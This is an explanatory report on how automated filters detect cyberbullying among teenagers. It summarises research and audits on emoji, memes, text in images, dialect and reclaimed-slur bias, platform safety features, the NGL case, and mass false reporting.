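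Intent is even harder to establish, although cyberbullying by definition involves deliberate harm and many platforms' rules refer to what the author meant. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) found in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* that training data rarely captures intent. Of 42 datasets of abusive language, 20 mentioned intent in the labelling instructions, 15 gave the labellers any context, and only three did both and also asked who the target was. The widely used classifier ToxicBERT flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat.

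They recommend giving models more of the conversation, including past exchanges between the same people, and asking users about their purpose before they post. Asking may make some people reconsider, but their answers are weak evidence of intent because a bully can choose "joking". Past exchanges are harder to fake. If the target has written "please stop" and the sender posts "let him cook" again under the next three videos, the sender's stated purpose hardly matters. An operator could also act on repetition and the target's reaction without trying to infer intent, at least for mild measures such as hiding the messages from the target.

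Young people can help by labelling examples and explaining new expressions. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4 on their participants' labels, its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 73.2%. Only Qwen2.5 had gained as much from background information. Fine-tuning also improved Llama 3.1, but it barely changed Qwen2.5 and made DeepSeek-R1 worse. The participants were mostly older teenagers and young adults, and only five were 13 to 15. Older participants and girls were more likely to find a message hurtful, so the labels will depend on who provides them.

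The work can also distress the people who do it. Li and colleagues required parental consent for participants under 18 and offered them access to social workers. An operator would need similar safeguards. It would also have to keep recruiting, because a fourteen-year-old who knows this year's slang may not know what fourteen-year-olds are saying three years later. If only one class understands a joke, the platform still depends on the target or a classmate to report it and explain why it hurts.

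## What happens when the insult is an emoji or an image?

Teenagers can insult someone without typing an offensive word, even a misspelled one. They can replace the insult with an emoji, add an emoji that turns a compliment into mockery, send a picture with the insult written in it, or pair a picture and caption that are harmless separately but insulting together. A text-only filter receives different input in each case.

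| What the recipient sees | What a text-only filter receives |
|---|---|
| "You're a" and a clown emoji | "You're a" and the emoji's code, or just "You're a" if the program strips out symbols |
| "Great goal" and a skull emoji, after an own goal | "Great goal" and the emoji's code, or just the compliment |
| A screenshot containing "ur an idiot" | A notice that someone sent a picture |
| A photo of a skunk with "love the way you smell today" | The caption if the sender typed it separately, otherwise only the notice |

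Some research on private messages also lacks the images. *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes of LGBTQ+ versus Heterosexual Youth* (2024) analyses 808 Instagram conversations in which young people had marked something as unsafe. Every picture in them appears only as a name followed by "sent an attachment".

### Emoji

Computers treat emoji as text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes the clown face, which a message usually stores as four bytes. But a classifier can use those bytes only if it was trained on examples that reflect what people mean by the emoji.

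The most detailed test of how classifiers handle emoji in hate speech is *Hatemoji* (2021). Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 2,126 short statements covering seven uses of emoji in hate speech. To see what a classifier was reacting to, they added 1,804 near-copies with the target changed, the sentiment reversed or the emoji removed. They tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity groups and a research classifier trained mostly on text, then retrained the research classifier on emoji.

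| Hateful statements | Perspective | Research classifier | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji replaces the group's name | 14% correct | 33% | 83% |
| Emoji replace the name and another key word | 0% | 3% | 70–79% |
| Negative emoji follows a neutral sentence | 73% | 69% | 87–99% |

Perspective correctly classified 98% of the first kind of statement when the group was named in words. An operator could therefore catch many of these insults by converting each emoji to its official name before classification. But official names don't always match what people mean. Kirk and colleagues found that Twitter users commonly referred to Muslims with an emoji officially described as a person wearing a turban. Converting the goat emoji would turn a message that means "you're the greatest of all time" into "you're a goat".

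Perspective's 73% score for emoji that change the tone overstates how well it detects their effect. It also labelled 65% of the neutral sentences hateful when they had no emoji, so it was mostly reacting to the mention of a group. It flagged 75% of one set of statements in which a friendly emoji had replaced a contemptuous one.

To retrain the classifier, ten annotators spent three weeks writing statements that it would get wrong. The first week's 2,000 or so examples raised its F1 on emoji statements from 0.49 to 0.77 and barely changed its score on ordinary text. The later examples added almost nothing. Even after retraining, the classifier wrongly flagged more than half of the neutral sentences without emoji. The test statements target whole groups, while "you're a clown" targets one person, so the percentages may not apply to bullying.

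Blocking particular emoji would not work well either. In *The Hidden Language of Harm*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge the role of each emoji in 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019. Few were offensive in themselves. Most intensified the offence, softened it or were unrelated to it, and many of the same emoji were common in all three roles. The researchers also sampled 1,000 tweets for each of the main emoji. They classed an emoji as frequently offensive if more than 30% of its tweets were offensive, so blocking an emoji just above that threshold would be wrong almost 70% of the time. These figures rely on a language model's judgement of sarcasm, which may be poor.

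Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing only the harmful emoji. In their tests, people found the edited tweets less offensive and thought they kept their meaning. But replacing the skull in a mocking "great goal" message with a friendlier emoji would turn the insult into a compliment the sender didn't intend.

### Text inside pictures

Text recognition software finds the writing in a picture, identifies the characters and passes them to a text classifier. Handwriting, decorative lettering and busy backgrounds cause errors. If the software reads 97% of characters correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all five letters of "idiot" right 0.97^5 ≈ 86% of the time. A misread insult is as unfamiliar to the classifier as a deliberately misspelled one.

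The software can also lose the layout. In a screenshot of a chat, position and colour show who wrote each message, but the classifier may receive only the combined text, such as "ur an idiot please stop". This matters because victims share screenshots too. *Understanding the Digital Lives of Youth* (Ali, Razi and colleagues, 2022) examined 11,062 private Instagram conversations donated by 100 people aged 13 to 21. In conversations that participants had marked as safe, quite a few of the screenshots showed unsafe conversations with somebody else. The researchers think participants were telling friends what had happened and looking for support. A filter that treated the recognised text as the sender's own words could block a victim's request for help.

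*KidsNanny* (2026) describes a child-safety system that saves computation by checking each image quickly and calling a language model only if it detects text. That model receives the words without the picture, which is enough to catch "ur an idiot" but not an insult that depends on the picture, such as the skunk. According to the paper, existing collections of unsafe images include some that contain text, but no known earlier work scored systems separately on those images. An overall score can therefore hide poor performance on screenshots.

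### A harmless picture with a harmless caption

The skunk example comes from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), a test built by Facebook's AI researchers. In a second example, the words "look how many people love you" appear over a picture of a tumbleweed in an empty landscape.

An operator might try scoring the picture and the caption separately and adding the results, but this cannot work for both jokes. Call the scores of the two pictures *skunk* and *tumbleweed*, the scores of the two captions *smell* and *love*, and the threshold T. To catch both insults, the filter needs

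skunk + smell > T and tumbleweed + love > T

so the four scores must add up to more than 2T. If the captions trade places, the results are puzzling but not cruel, and the filter should let them through:

skunk + love ≤ T and tumbleweed + smell ≤ T

The same four scores must also add up to 2T or less. No set of scores can meet both conditions, so the model has to score the picture and the caption together.

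A joint image-and-text model does this by cutting the picture into small squares and converting each into a list of numbers, much as it does with each token of text. The attention step can then connect "smell" with the squares that show the skunk. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes. A 336 × 336-pixel picture cut into 14-pixel squares produces 24 × 24 = 576 units, compared with about 180 tokens for the instructions and text. Because the picture makes up most of the input, running a joint model on every message takes a lot of computing power.

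To test whether models combine a meme's image and text, Kiela and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 memes, which annotators recreated from real ones using licensed photos. For each hateful meme, the annotators looked for a different picture or caption that would make it harmless, and the researchers added these harmless versions to the dataset. A model that had only learned to associate a certain word or image with hate would misclassify them. Each meme took an average of 27 minutes' work. Half of the memes in the test set are hateful, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

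| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52–53% |
| Text only | 63% |
| Separate scores, averaged | 63% |
| Best joint model | 69% |
| People | 85% |

Averaging separate scores for the text and the picture was hardly better than ignoring the picture. In the competition that followed, Velioglu and Rose reached 76.5% accuracy by combining models that process text and images together, and came third out of 3,173 participants (*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, 2020).

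Kiela and colleagues count a meme as hateful only if it attacks people for characteristics such as religion, race or disability. A skunk joke telling a classmate that she smells is outside that definition, so a model trained on their labels could get a perfect score on their test and still let the joke through.

In 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues built a harder test of 500 memes, using 25 techniques, including sarcasm, masked slurs and visual metaphors, and adapting each to ten target groups. They tested small open models as well as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They report that models with good results on older collections did little better than chance on this one. In their summary comparison, a model without examples from the new collection has an F1 of 46 to 47 out of 100, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. A coin toss would score about 49, because two thirds of the memes are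 hateful.

The researchers then used 500 of the 5,000 memes to train a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers at each layer, which raised the score to between 72 and 75. Such a quick gain suggests the model could already extract much of the relevant information but was not using it properly. But the same four researchers made and labelled all the memes, so the model may partly have learned their habits.

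*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen2-7B correctly described a meme about a family trip in Mexico but missed its cruel irony. The best model in the paper's comparison, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of about 0.6 for hateful memes, and one open model missed roughly two thirds of them. Qwen2-7B and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024, and today's strongest models probably do better.

### Sound, text and pictures in one video

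A video adds speech and movement. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026), a study of TikTok, proposes a preliminary classification of the ways users alter written text, sound and images to avoid moderation. It treats all three as parts of one way of communicating, because users move easily between them. A filter for such videos has to transcribe the speech, read the words on screen, examine the images and match them all in time. If it handles each separately, it can miss a sentence that starts in speech and ends with a gesture.

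Users also have to guess whether the caption, the sound or the picture triggers moderation. They find out by trial and error, Daniel Klug, a lecturer in multimedia production, told iMEdD Lab for *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store*. Some had seen TikTok ban one video and leave up a nearly identical one. The TikTok study classifies techniques but doesn't measure how often they work.

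### Matching known images

An operator that has already removed a humiliating photo can block new copies without interpreting the image. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the image and compares it with a list of hashes for banned images. Park, Gracie and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Detection of Risky Images Shared by Youth on Social Media*, note that police use this method to find images of child sexual abuse, but that edits such as a watermark can defeat it.

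An exact hash produces a different code if even one pixel changes. A more tolerant method shrinks the picture to, say, an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each of the 64 squares is lighter or darker than average. A small watermark might change three squares, and an operator that allows up to eight differences would still find the copy, but cropping can change far more squares.

People put many different captions on the same meme image, so a hash that tolerates small caption changes could block the friendly versions along with the cruel one. Hash matching also cannot catch a photo too new to be in the database of known images.

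### Pictures that only classmates understand

Suppose a pupil posts a photo of a boy eating lunch alone, with no caption. Strangers see only a boy with a tray, but his classmates know that the others moved to another table when he sat down, and that the photo is there to remind him. A model could identify every object in the picture and still be unable to detect the insult.

Such pictures are most likely to circulate in private messages, which researchers can rarely study. Much of the evidence comes from young people in the United States who donated their Instagram data. *Unfiltered* (2025), a study of body shaming, describes a collection of more than seven million messages from 195 accounts, gathered between 2020 and mid-2022. Its participants were 13 to 21, so some were adults. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025)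 describes a separate collection of 80,053 messages from 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of whom were at risk of suicide.

In *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024) found that young people and outside reviewers largely disagreed about which pictures, videos and recordings were harmful. The researchers asked 100 young people to mark anything in their messages that had made them or someone else feel unsafe. Six research assistants, aged 18 to their early twenties, then checked the same conversations. The young people marked 41 pictures, videos and recordings. The assistants marked 645 but missed 29 of the 41 items that the young people had marked.

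The assistants mostly marked sexual jokes between friends. Among the items the young people marked, 88% targeted them personally, and harassment was the most common label. One participant reported a meme of a student in class, with a caption about no longer knowing what was going on. It looked innocuous to the assistants, but the participant felt targeted by it. The young people's labels were also incomplete because participants did not mark screenshots in which they harassed others.

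A classifier learns from these labels. In the 2023 study, Park and colleagues worked with 50,442 images from 41 participants, of which the young people or the assistants had marked 550 as risky. Their classifier, which also had to name the type of risk, had 83.1% accuracy, but 19.6% precision and 16.9% recall. It recognised 92% of the harmless images but, on average, only 12.5% of the images in each risk category. It had little chance to learn what upsets teenagers because there were so few risky examples and most of the labels came from the assistants.

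### What encryption hides

Text recognition, joint models and image matching cannot run on the servers of an end-to-end encrypted service, but the operator can still see who contacts whom, when and how often (metadata). Ali, Razi and colleagues (2023) expected Instagram to encrypt private messages soon, so in *Getting Meta* they tested how useful this metadata is.

Researchers collected conversations from 172 people aged 13 to 21, who had marked 2,389 as unsafe and 15,397 as safe. To analyse the pictures, they used one program to describe each photo and another to read the text in screenshots. They first used equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations, then the real proportions.

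| Information used | Accuracy, equal numbers | F1 for unsafe conversations, real proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 83% | 0.66 |
| Text | 82% | 0.46 |
| Pictures | 70% | 0.57 |

Combining all three raised accuracy on the equal sample to 85%, only slightly higher than with metadata alone. Response time was the most useful clue. Unsafe conversations tended to be short, and participants often stopped replying.

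This is encouraging for encrypted services, but less so for victims of bullying at school. About 70% of the conversations with harassment were with strangers, and the metadata classifier tended to misjudge longer conversations and those with people the participant knew. It also used the participants' own descriptions of their relationship with the other person, which a platform would not normally have.

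*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) suggests that a nudity detector on the phone itself could warn users that they are about to do something risky and encourage them to report the conversation if they become concerned. The picture would not have to leave the phone unless the user reported it. The detector could work for nudity because nudity is visible in the image, but it would not flag an ordinary photo of a boy eating his lunch that was sent to mock him.

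## How well do filters in use perform, and whom do they block by mistake?

Most of the scores so far come from classifiers that researchers ran on their own computers. A filter on a live service can perform quite differently, because the operator sets the threshold, adds word lists and keeps changing the system. Outsiders rarely get to measure the result, since they shouldn't send abuse to real users and platforms seldom explain why a message didn't appear.

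### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch, a live-streaming service where viewers chat beside the video, offers a way around both problems. It is not mainly for teenagers, but its chat has to move quickly, like chat in a game. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested Twitch's AutoMod tool, which uses machine learning to hold suspicious messages for a moderator to review. Streamers choose which kinds of content it filters and how strictly.

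The researchers set up streams that nobody else could see. One program posted messages in the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back, with the reason it gave. They sent about 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the programs, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts.

The main test used more than 107,000 comments from four existing collections. The researchers turned on all the filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting.

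| Collection | Hateful messages blocked | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (artificial, mostly implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real posts) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 78% of the hateful messages overall and 94% in the worst case. On DynaHate it blocked acceptable messages as often as hateful ones, so its decisions there were no better than chance. DynaHate's deliberately difficult examples raise the 16% in the last row, so that figure doesn't measure how often Twitch blocks ordinary remarks.

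AutoMod relied heavily on slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 slur-free hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110. In a separate check with a language model, about 90% of the hateful messages AutoMod had missed contained no swear words, and nearly 73% of the acceptable DynaHate messages it had blocked contained them.

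AutoMod's reliance on words also leads it to block harmless messages. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. It blocked "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but delivered a message whose writer found trans students gross and proposed a separate class for them. The test sentences were built around phrases likely to set off a filter, so the percentages don't measure how often AutoMod blocks harmless chat in general.

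Changing the spelling also got phrases past AutoMod. The researchers altered 50 sensitive phrases in six ways, and for some kinds of alteration the share that AutoMod caught fell from 100% to 4%. It still caught a few very common slurs under all but one of the alterations, perhaps because Twitch has put more effort into those words.

To test whether AutoMod uses conversational context, the researchers sent 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless messages, it blocked the same 35. They conclude that AutoMod does not use context, but the test is weak because unrelated harmless remarks give even a careful human moderator little reason to change a decision.

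Better filtering was possible with the technology of the time. Shukla and colleagues had seven open language models judge messages from the collections using Twitch's guidelines. The models' recall ranged from 72% to 86%, compared with 24% for AutoMod in the same comparison. Their F1 scores imply a precision of roughly 66% to 80%, so the higher recall did not come from flagging everything. However, the models did not have to keep up with a live chat, and Twitch may have changed AutoMod since. *Lost in Moderation*, which tested commercial moderation services on similar collections, also found that most missed implicit hate and blocked too much educational and reclaimed language.

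The audit covers English-language hate speech against groups. It does not cover the personal insults that make up much of the bullying among teenagers, such as "idiot" or "nobody likes you".

### Tests of teenagers' accounts

Meta introduced Instagram Teen Accounts in September 2024, with private profiles, limits on who can send messages, and a filter called Hidden Words meant to hide offensive comments and message requests. In an early test, the 5Rights Foundation (2025), a children's rights organisation, called the changes a step towards safety but still found risky contact recommendations and sexualised content.

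A much larger review, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, followed in September 2025. For this review, Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed. They created accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and hostile users, tried each feature in March and again in June and July, and recorded the screen.

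They rated eight features green (worked as described) and nine yellow (helped but had serious limitations). The other 30 were red. Nine of those could not be triggered and seemed to have been discontinued, and the rest could be bypassed by accident or with less than three minutes' effort.

The tools against bullying did badly. The testers sent a message from one teen account to another that combined a sexist insult with a call for the recipient to kill herself. It arrived unfiltered and without a warning. They also posted "you are so ugly and stupid", an example from Meta's announcement of its comment warnings, and no warning appeared. A similar warning for captions failed in March but worked in July, until the testers altered the spelling. Another filter let users block words they chose, but a teenager would have to type in each expected insult and its likely misspellings.

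One search test suggests that filters can miss disguised language even when the company has software that can read it. When the testers misspelled a search about self-starvation, Meta's AI assistant recognised the topic, but the search results on the same screen recommended accounts with eating disorder content. Meta evidently had not used that software to screen the results.

Meta told the BBC that the review "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts" (*Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*). The company said that teenagers with the new protections experienced less sensitive content and unwanted contact, and that it had moved some supposedly missing tools into other features. Neither claim shows whether Hidden Words catches insults.

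The review has other limits. Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws, and the testers did not measure how often teenagers come across harmful content. Counting features also gives equal weight to a tool for pinning friendly comments and a filter for threats. But the failures with plain insults are hard to dismiss, because the testers used very ordinary ones.

In June 2026, a joint centre of New York University and Northeastern University published a test of 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Thirty-five passed, meaning that they worked as advertised and were easy for a child to find and use. According to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, 34 of the other 51 were broken, nine could not be triggered and eight were merely too hard to find. On all four platforms, every feature meant to prevent or detect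 cyberbullying failed. Many features relied on lists of blocked terms, and misspelling a term was often enough to get past them.

Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, reports failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. These correspond to 8, 19, 12 and 12 failing features, a total of 51. The chart on Northeastern's page gives 20 for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, for a total of 50. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

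The companies disputed the findings. Snapchat said that many of them came from deliberate attempts to bypass its protections, which ordinary users don't make. This is a fair objection to some of the tests, but teenagers who want to insult someone do try to bypass protections. Meta argued that some features reported as missing may have had no reason to appear.

Instagram's most specific reply concerned the prompt that asks people to reconsider a hurtful comment. The testers had posted curses and "no body likes you" between two teen accounts without seeing the prompt. Instagram said it isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. If so, the feature worked as intended in this test, but the design excludes much school bullying, because classmates often follow each other. The same rule might also explain why the prompt didn't appear in the 2025 review.

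The two reviews are not fully independent, since Laura Edelson of Northeastern led the later one and also co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy. Both found that default settings such as private accounts were more dependable than tools that have to recognise harmful language. In 2026 the researchers also praised TikTok's version for under-13s, which removes comments and messages altogether, though this protects children by preventing them from talking to other users.

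Even a filter that enforced the written rules perfectly would miss much of the bullying. Fairplay cites a review of content that Instagram users had reported as bullying. More than 90% of that content broke no rule. In half of the most severe cases, the content looked harmless or even friendly to a reviewer who didn't know the background.

### The NGL case

NGL ("not gonna lie") is an anonymous question app. The company told parents that "world class AI content moderation" would filter out bullying. In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office accused the company of deceiving parents (FTC, 2024).

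According to the FTC, a media outlet reported that the NGL app let through messages such as "You're ugly", "You're a loser" and "Everyone hates you". These insults are not disguised, and even a short list of phrases would have stopped them. ZwillGen, a law firm, quotes NGL as saying that its system included "rule-based character pattern-matching algorithms", which should have been well suited to catching them.

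According to the complaint, some of the upsetting messages came from NGL itself, which sent users computer-generated messages such as "are you straight?" that seemed to come from friends, then sold them a subscription that was supposed to reveal the sender. A better filter for incoming messages would not have stopped the company's own messages.

NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million, of which $4.5 million was for customers. According to the FTC's announcement, the proposed order bans them from offering the app to anyone under 18 and from misrepresenting how well any AI system filters out cyberbullying. Because the case was settled, no trial tested the allegations, and the FTC's accounts give no figure for how many insults the filter missed. The case is still useful as a precedent because the FTC treats a company's claims about its AI as factual statements that need proof, so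 a platform that advertises a filter against bullying should have test results to support the claim.

### Reclaimed words

A stricter filter would also have blocked more harmless messages, and some groups of users would have lost more of them than others.

Some LGBTQ people use words that began as slurs to describe themselves or their friends, a practice linguists call reclamation. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested how language models handle reclaimed slurs. They took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and selected those that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that a toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur in each with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with different slurs.

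Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the results twice, first assuming that the writer belonged to the group the word refers to, and then assuming that the writer did not. They also marked whether the text itself suggested that the writer was a member. The researchers can therefore separate the effect of the word from the effect of who used it, which a word list cannot do.

All five models did worst on posts that suggested the writer was a member of the group, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less. These posts were the least likely to be harmful. Telling the models who the writer was and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little.

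The models may have classified more than a quarter of these posts correctly despite an F1 score of 0.24, because F1 can be low when few posts are harmful. Suppose that 5 of 100 posts are harmful and a model flags 45, including all five. Its recall is 100% and its precision 11%, so its F1 is 0.20, although it has classified 60 of the 100 posts correctly. The other 40 are harmless posts that it flagged by mistake, which is still a bad result for their writers.

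The researchers also chose posts that one classifier had already misjudged, so the test posts are harder to classify than ordinary LGBTQ conversation. The annotators who gave their age were 25 to 34, and teenagers may use the words differently. Even within a community, people disagree about who may use which word. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study by members of communities that have reclaimed the slurs it examines, concludes that automated moderation misses these differences.

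Asking teenagers about their sexuality or gender identity would be a poor way to inform a filter, because some have told nobody and a bully could lie to get permission to use a slur. The filter would need less private information if it looked at how the recipient responds or whether the writer is describing themselves.

One of the templates came from a post in which someone said a stranger had called them a slur in the street. If a filter blocks this post, it treats the victim of the insult as the person who said it.

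### Dialect

Filters can also penalise people for the variety of English they write. Several studies have found that classifiers rate African American English as more offensive than standard American English. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces much of this to the training data. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, models trained on widely used hate speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in African American English. That same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter collections and found racial bias in all of them.

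Part of the problem comes from the labels used to train filters. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. In later work, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would learn both errors. An operator can reduce the problem by choosing annotators who know the dialect, but this costs more than hiring any available annotators.

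These results are several years old, but some of the models are still in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested ToxicBERT, the classifier that mistook a complaint about unwashed dishes for a threat. On average, its toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English, and its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. These averages don't show how many people a filter would block, because that depends on the threshold, the score at which it starts blocking messages. Suppose two harmless messages score 0.25 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.8. A filter with a threshold of 0.80 would deliver both, but one with a threshold of 0.40 would block the second.

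Ghimire argues that the threshold, which looks neutral because it is the same for everyone, does more harm than the biased score. Their effects can't really be separated, since a single threshold would be fair if the scores were. But the example shows why an operator who lowers the threshold to catch more bullying should count false positives separately for each group of users, because the overall rate could rise only slightly while the filter wrongly blocks one group's messages much more often.

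### Teenagers looking for help

Teenagers in distress often need to use the words that a filter looks for. Someone who writes "he told me to kill myself" is asking for help, and the most alarming words are someone else's, as in the screenshots that victims share with friends.

Blocking a search term can also fail these users. Instagram said it had blocked a hashtag about recovering from an eating disorder, but when Fairplay's testers typed part of it, the app suggested alternatives that led to similar eating disorder content. In the 2026 test, typing the start of "eating disorder" on a child's account brought up suggestions with deliberate misspellings. A teenager looking for other people in recovery could therefore lose the obvious way to find them and be offered a worse one. Platforms say they direct such searches to support services, which helps a teenager who wants a helpline but is less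 useful to one who wants to talk to someone their own age.

None of these studies counts how many requests for help a filter blocks. An operator could estimate the number by having trained staff read a sample of blocked messages. This would take less work than searching for missed abuse because the filter has already collected the blocked messages. The staff would need to handle them carefully, as some will come from children in danger.

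### Do warnings change behaviour?

Besides blocking a message, a platform can warn its sender, which is supposed to prevent further insults. Roblox introduced real-time warnings in May 2025. It reports that, in experiments that year, notifications and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from users' reports of abuse by 6%.

A fall in filtered messages could mean that people are sending less abuse or that the filter is catching less of it. In an invented example, players send 1,000 abusive messages before warnings begin, and the filter catches 80% of them.

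| | Abusive messages sent | Share caught | Filtered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before warnings | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Afterwards, if players send less abuse | 950 | 80% | 760 | 190 |
| Afterwards, if players disguise more of it | 1,000 | 76% | 760 | 240 |

Filtered messages fall by 5% in both cases, but players receive slightly less abuse in the first and 20% more in the second. The second case is a real possibility on Roblox, because the chat audit found users probing the filter, and users learn from a warning that they need to try again.

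The drop in penalties is some evidence against this explanation. Players who receive a disguised insult can usually read and report it, so if senders had merely become better at disguising insults, penalties from reports should have stayed level or risen. But moderators may uphold fewer reports when the wording is obscure, and players may report less if they see that the system has already warned someone.

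Time-outs make both figures harder to interpret, because a player who cannot chat sends no abuse, whether or not the warning has changed their mind. Roblox tested the notifications and time-outs together and has not published the size or length of the experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the effect came from persuasion or whether it lasted. Some of the filtered messages will also have been harmless, and players may have learned to avoid innocent phrases that the filter blocks.

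Roblox could settle much of this by having people who know the slang count the abuse in random samples of delivered chat from players with and without warnings. It could also compare the two groups some weeks later. For now, the most likely interpretation is that the warnings have a small positive effect. An effect of 5% or 6% is worth having on a platform with billions of messages a day, but nearly all of the abuse would remain.

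### Rewriting what players type

Since March 2026, Roblox has also reworded some messages. If a player types "Hurry tf up!", other players see "Hurry up!" and a notice that the text has been rephrased. At launch the feature covered only profanity in chat within games. A rephrased message still counts as a violation, and players who keep swearing face the same penalties as before.

The main argument for rephrasing messages is that it does less harm than blocking them. Roblox gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster. Rephrasing lets the friend read the warning, which hash marks would have hidden. It also makes some false positives less harmful, because a player may still get most of a wrongly flagged message across. Roblox adds that everyone in the chat sees an example of acceptable wording. Two members of its Teen Council praised the idea, but as company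 advisers they are not an independent sample of teenagers.

Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* argues that the feature sets a dangerous precedent. Another operator, or a government, could use the same technique to soften political opinions, and could show the changed version only to other people so that the writer never found out. Roblox's notice to everyone in the chat is an important safeguard, but an operator could remove it.

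One parent who read the article worried that children would learn that swearing at people has no effect. Another reader pointed out that a system that can make a message milder could also make it worse, and that the records might then show the altered version as what the person wrote. Roblox admits that it "won't always rephrase things perfectly" and has published no error rate.

If the software removes only the swear word from a bullying message, the message is still hostile. If it turned "get lost, you damn idiot" into "please leave", the target would be spared the insult but might not realise that someone was harassing them, and a moderator would need the original to judge a complaint. Rephrasing is therefore easier to defend when a player swears at a monster than when a player swears at a classmate. Roblox hopes eventually to retire the hash marks entirely, which would require an acceptable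 way to handle abuse between players too.

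## How do false reports become a form of bullying?

Teenagers can report an insult that the filter missed, but the person who sent it can also file false reports against them. Suppose a girl posts videos of her dog, and a classmate falsely reports her account for impersonating someone else. If the platform accepts the report, she loses the account, although the classmate has written nothing that a text classifier could score. One such report may achieve nothing, so some people turn to mass reporting, which means sending many reports against one target, as a group or with a script, to get content removed or an account suspended.

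### From the button to the penalty

A user who reports a post or an account picks a reason from a menu, such as spam, hate speech or self-harm, and the report joins a queue for review. If the platform upholds the report, the violation may stay on the account's record, in addition to any immediate penalty. The number of reports can affect this process at several points, even if the platform has no rule to delete anything that collects, say, 50 reports.

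The number of reports against a user can determine whether anyone reviews the case. The team game League of Legends once had a system called the Tribunal, in which experienced players judged others. According to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015), only players with more than a few hundred reports came before it. About 100 to 150 reviewers then read the chat from up to five matches and voted. Reports alone could not convict anyone, but a player who had been rude in one of those matches risked a ban, while equally rude players avoided one because fewer people had reported them.

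Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?* that some platforms hide heavily reported content until a moderator can review it. They add that moderators may be more willing to remove something if enough users have complained. Even a short delay can matter to a teenager, for example if a party invitation stays hidden until the party is over.

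Some platforms may suspend an account automatically after enough reports, which is the most serious effect and the hardest for outsiders to confirm.

Reporting many videos gives moderators more chances to make a mistake, and the resulting violations add up on the account's record. Suppose moderators ignore the number of reports but wrongly uphold 2% of false ones, and a group reports 40 of the girl's videos. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that she loses at least one video is 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%. If the platform suspends accounts after three violations, the chance that she loses the account is about 5%.

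### Teenagers with reporting scripts

The Los Angeles Times' *I need my girlfriend off TikTok* (2021) describes programs that let one person send TikTok many reports. The creator of one said he was a 14-year-old from Denmark, though the newspaper could not confirm his identity. He called his program a force for good and said he wanted to get rid of people who spread false information or made fun of others. But some people wanted such programs for other purposes, including one who wrote under a download link, "I really want to see my local classmates banned."

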